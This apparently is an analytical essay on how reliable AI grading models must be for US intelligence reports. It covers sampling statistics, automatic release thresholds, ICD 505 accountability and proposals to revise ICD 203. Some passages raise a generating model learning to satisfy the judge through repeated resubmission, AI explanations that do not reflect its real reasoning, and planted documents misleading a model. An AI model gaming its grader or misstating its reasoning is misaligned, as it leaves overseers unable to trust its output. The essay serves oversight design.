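How good a grader has to be depends on how much harm a wrong grade can do before someone notices it. A grader that misses four in ten serious faults can still help someone revise a draft, because the writer checks its comments and other people read the result, but it is dangerous if nobody reads the report between the grade and the decision.

### Feedback on a draft

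Feedback requires the least evidence that the grader is accurate, because the writer can check each comment against the text. The evaluator only needs to know whether most comments point to a real problem and which kinds of fault the grader tends to miss. A few dozen reports with hand-labeled faults are enough to establish both. The feedback should list faulty passages under each standard and leave out the scores, because a writer who sees a score will be tempted to edit to raise it.

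A missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a clean result may lead the writer to stop looking. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Analysts could also give too much weight to a clean result from a grader, so the result should list what the tool didn't check, such as whether the report missed a plausible alternative.

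The risk is greater when the writer is also a model, because software can keep sending the draft back until the grader reports no problems. In that case, the grader has to pass the test that varies form and substance independently, and the final grade should come from a different judge.

### Following one system over time

When a developer wants to know whether an update improved a system's reports, grading errors on individual reports matter less, as long as the grader makes the same kinds of error before and after the update. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to test their AI for unexpected shifts in performance. Those tests should cover the model judge, because a shift in the judge looks just like a change in the reports.

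To tell them apart, the evaluator can keep a batch of old reports and have the judge grade it again each time. Suppose the average Logic grade rises from 1.9 to 2.1 for new reports after an update, and from 1.9 to 2.0 for the old batch. The old reports haven't changed, so about half of the apparent gain comes from the judge.

The developer should look at the score on each standard, since a total can hide a decline on one of them. The worst mistake is to take better-looking prose for better analysis, because the developer will then keep changing the system in the wrong direction. If the developer tunes the system to the scores, a rising average means little without the crossed test and a set of problems with known answers.

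### Choosing between systems

When an agency compares systems, the judge may score one too high because of the length or style of its reports, or because the same company built the judge and that system. The agency therefore needs human scores for a sample of reports from every system. It also needs to test the systems on problems with known answers, since the system with the most polished reports may be wrong more often.

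Luck can also inflate the top score. Suppose an agency grades ten equally good systems, and each system's average total has a standard error of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring system will typically score nearly 0.8 points above the average of the ten by chance alone. The agency should grade the two or three best systems again on new questions, and use only the second result to describe how good the winner is.

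A profile is usually more useful than a total here, because a buyer may care more about Logic than about charts. A single score is acceptable if the buyer chose the rule for combining the ratings before seeing them. Choosing the worse system is a serious error, because that system will write every report until the agency replaces it.

### Sampling published reports

US agencies mostly use the grades to check how well their published products meet the standards and to find where analysts need training. According to Riehle, ODNI grades a random sample of products each year, and the DIA's evaluation board grades one every six months. The DIA has two analysts from a different division grade each product, and encourages every analyst to serve as a grader at least once. It reports the scores in aggregate and doesn't give analysts their individual results. Because the products are graded after publication,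 this practice isn't a precedent for using a score to decide whether to publish a report.

These programs can lapse. When Riehle began managing counterintelligence analysis for the Defense Department in 2011, he found an evaluation process that "was not serious" and produced little usable data. He rebuilt it on the DIA's model, but the new process didn't last long after he left.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) found similar gaps. It covered the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centers and US Cyber Command, but not the Air Force's center. All four had programs to apply ICD 203, and the three service centers ran the evaluation boards that the directive requires. Cyber Command had run its board voluntarily but hadn't held one since March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

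During the pandemic, new analysts at all four organizations also did not receive training in the standards. In a survey by the Defense Analytic Tradecraft Council, respondents said gaps in training were their top tradecraft challenge. The inspector general recommended guidance on evaluation programs, help from the DIA in restarting Cyber Command's board, and training for the senior staff who review junior analysts' work. Defense officials agreed, and the inspector general kept the recommendations open until it could verify the changes.

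The evaluation covered training and procedures, so its findings don't show how good the products were. They still matter for AI grading, because an agency without trained human graders can't properly test a model judge.

A sample also has to be large enough to find rare flaws. If 2 percent of reports are seriously flawed, a random sample of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing none of them. An agency that finds no serious flaws in 60 reports can't rule out that almost 5 percent of its reports have one. Wrongly concluding that the reports are sound is the most harmful error here, because the same flaw may keep appearing in new reports.

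A model judge can grade every report instead of a sample, and the evaluator can correct the total for its known errors. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of sound reports and 40 percent of seriously flawed ones, so it fails 10 percent of the sound ones and 60 percent of the flawed ones. If it fails 15 percent of all reports, the estimated share of flawed reports is:

(0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10

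The estimated share of flawed reports is sensitive to small mistakes in the judge's error rates. If the judge really fails 12 percent of sound reports, the same formula puts the flawed share at only about 6 percent. People therefore have to keep grading a random sample to measure the judge's errors. The agency should publish the estimate with its uncertainty, and use the profile to find where the faults are.

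### Releasing reports without human review

Now suppose an agency uses this judge to decide which of 1,000 reports to release, and 100 of them are seriously flawed:

| | Sound | Seriously flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Judge fails | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 870 reports, or 87 percent. It also lowers the share of seriously flawed reports from 10 percent of those written to 4.7 percent of those released. But 40 flawed reports still reach readers, who may trust them more because they passed a check.

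What a pass means also depends on how many flawed reports the system writes. With the same judge:

| Flawed reports per 1,000 | Reports that pass | Flawed reports that pass | Share of passing reports that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 890 | 8 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 850 | 40 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 750 | 120 | 16% |

A threshold that works for routine shipping summaries may be unsafe for assessments of a foreign leader's intentions, because more of those assessments may be flawed and the judge may make more mistakes on the harder subject.

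The agency can compare the harm from flawed reports with the work of reviewing them. If human reviewers would catch all 40 seriously flawed reports, releasing the 850 reports unreviewed saves about 21 reviews for each flawed report released. This makes sense only if saving those 21 reviews outweighs the harm from one seriously flawed report. Raters in *Better Together* managed 16 reports a day, so 21 reviews would take one person about a day and a third. If reviewers would catch only half of the flawed reports, the work saved for each one they would have caught doubles. In both cases, the work saved is tiny compared with the possible harm from a false report of nuclear components on a ship.

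A stricter threshold reduces the number of flawed reports released. If it passes only 60 percent of sound reports and 10 percent of flawed ones, the agency releases 550 reports, of which 10 are flawed, and people review the other 450. The looser threshold would release 300 more reports, 30 of them flawed. That would save only 10 reviews for each additional flawed report released, well below the looser threshold's average of 21.

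A failed report shouldn't simply go back to the model for another try. If the judge passes 40 percent of flawed reports on each attempt and the attempts are independent, about 78 of every 100 flawed reports will pass within three attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but a model that learns to satisfy the judge could get even more flawed reports through. A person should look at failed reports, or at least check what changed before the judge grades them again.

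Releasing reports without review requires all of the earlier tests. The agency has to know that a report's sources support its claims, that the judge catches serious faults even in well-formatted text, and that reports which pass are usually right. For urgent reports, the agency should also test whether the stated reasons for a conclusion are the real ones. The judge should require a minimum grade on each of the most important standards, and readers should see a report's grade profile as well as the fact that it passed.

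The tests need many flawed reports. If the agency wants at most 1 percent of released reports to be flawed, a judge that passes 90 percent of sound reports can pass only about 8 of the 100 flawed ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that the judge meets this limit, the agency would have to test it on at least 36 flawed reports and see none pass. The test reports should resemble the flawed reports the system writes, because a judge that catches planted faults may miss other kinds.

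The count of flawed reports also doesn't show whether the flaws are related. A foreign government could plant one false document that misleads the model in all 40 reports. Readers might then take the reports' agreement as confirmation, which would probably do more damage than 40 unrelated mistakes.

No published test shows that a grader is good enough to release important assessments by itself. Thorburn and colleagues, whom Riehle cites, also argue that ratings based on ICD 203 aren't a valid measure of analytic rigor. Automatic release is defensible for routine items that do little harm when they are wrong and that the agency can quickly correct. But a 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, claims that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. The essay gives no examples and makes the claim in a passage on imagery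 analysis, so these products may be much simpler than a written assessment.

### Who answers for the judgment

ODNI's general rule, in ICD 505, is that intelligence personnel "remain responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions derived from AI, and must be able to challenge or reject the AI's findings when appropriate. The rule works well when an analyst uses AI to draft a report and then approves it.

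Responsibility is less clear if one model writes a report and another releases it. The responsible person could be the official who requested the report, the manager who runs the system, or the person who set the threshold. ICD 505 leaves each agency, through its chief AI officer, to set up a process for identifying who is accountable for inaccurate outputs. The question is already a practical one because the CIA has had AI generate an intelligence report.

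The best candidate is the official who approves the threshold, because that person decides in advance how many flawed reports the agency will release. In the example, approving the looser threshold means accepting about 40 flawed reports per thousand. The official should put that figure in writing and sign it, and each report should name an office that can answer questions.

Readers also need to know that a model wrote the report. The October 2024 framework *National Security Memorandum on AI* allowed agencies to disseminate analysis based solely on AI outputs only with a sufficient warning. ICD 505 covers more cases, because it requires notice, such as a watermark, whenever AI produced or "substantially influenced" intelligence data. But it makes exceptions for operational reasons, security, and the protection of sources and methods.

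The 2024 warning rule has probably lapsed. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the new memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum and "associated guidance", which probably includes its companion framework. The notice rule in ICD 505 is a separate requirement, though ODNI was reviewing all intelligence community policies that spring.

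The new memorandum also orders further policy on governing AI, which could bring back a similar warning. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, a legal summary, says the memorandum holds commanders and agency directors accountable for keeping up with the rules on privacy and civil liberties. An analysis from Fudan University goes further and says the memorandum places responsibility for the use of AI within the military and intelligence chains of command. That would make someone in the chain answerable, but wouldn't settle who is responsible for a particular mistaken judgment.

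### Proposals to change the standards

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) asks whether a generative AI tool can meet ICD 203. He is a government analyst who wrote the paper as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. He examines only the Distinguishing and Alternatives standards, because they seemed easiest to test with a simple tool. He concludes that AI tools may well be able to meet both, but he reports no experimental results, only conditions for an experiment.

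McMahon's conditions are specific enough for a scoring sheet. Suppose a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that writes only that the suspect drove "evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. McMahon wants the tool to report the facts first, then cite a source for treating such driving as a sign of counter-surveillance. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool has to revise its findings. An evaluator can test this by adding the later report and running the request again.

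McMahon argues that ODNI should amend ICD 203 now. His proposed text would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He would put it under objectivity, which isn't one of the nine standards that raters score, so it would give analysts a duty without changing the grade. The text also assumes an analyst is involved, so it doesn't cover assessments produced without one.

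An analyst who is held responsible for an assessment may still let AI do the thinking. McMahon cites studies in which AI helped some knowledge workers do better, while others let its judgment replace their own. He also asks ODNI to set up a standing working group on AI and the standards. Two committees would run a "pre-mortem", in which one imagines how agencies will use AI and the other works out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

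Perhaps his most useful recommendation is that the tools be designed to follow principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of which says that explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The nine standards don't test for this faithfulness. The experiments with planted hints suggest that the principle would be hard to satisfy, but it would at least give evaluators a reason to test for faithfulness.

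The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns of tradecraft becoming performative. It proposes keeping the core principles and expanding the standards. The expanded standards would require agencies to describe the data that went into an AI tool, record the prompts, and explain why they chose a particular model. The essay also calls for rules for dashboards and other visual products, because a high-quality visual can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports.

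These records would help an evaluator reproduce a result. But the essay also recommends that agencies build the standards into AI tools. If the tools merely add the required features, this could encourage the performance the essay warns about.

The essay in The Cipher Brief that mentions reports with minimal human involvement argues that tradecraft is holding intelligence agencies back more than technology is. It wants leaders to redesign the standards for AI without abandoning them, starting from four questions it attributes to the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis:

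- How should analysts source and validate AI-assisted analysis?
- How much confidence should accompany an insight from a machine?
- How can analysts distinguish AI synthesis from human judgment?
- What standards should apply to AI-generated content in finished intelligence?

The existing standards cover much of this. The sourcing standard covers methods, and the rules on confidence apply whoever wrote the report. The standard on distinguishing requires a report to separate judgments from information, but not to identify whose judgments they are. A short addition could fix that.

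The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes a bigger change, in which agencies would use AI to record each step of an analysis and deliver a searchable, auditable log instead of a finished product. It argues that the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed usually get lost when the analyst writes up the results. A log would give evaluators much more to check, but they would still have to separate what software recorded from a model's account of its own reasoning. A commander with ten minutes to read would still need a summary, which someone would have to grade.

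Others doubt that more rules are the answer. Josh Kerbel, whom Riehle quotes, fears that agencies treat the standards as the whole of analytic quality. He wants more creative thinking about complex systems, which he thinks conflicts with following a standard set of rules. His criticism predates AI-written reports, but it may matter more now that a model can follow the rules so easily.

In 2026, *Studies in Intelligence* also published several articles that approach the problem more broadly. *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, calls for the most change. He proposes a new way of thinking about the whole craft of intelligence, and investments and policy changes to support it. He warns that without change, the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realize it.

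*AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate because they can't observe foreign governments or make sense of all the information themselves. On this view, an agency that lets a model write and release a report passes on work that decision-makers entrusted to it, which is a good reason to keep the agency answerable for the result.

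Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, is more worried about speed. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, he argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, and can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He adds that these pressures rarely lead to immediate errors. If he is right, the grades on individual reports could stay high for years while the analysts who have to check those reports get worse at it.
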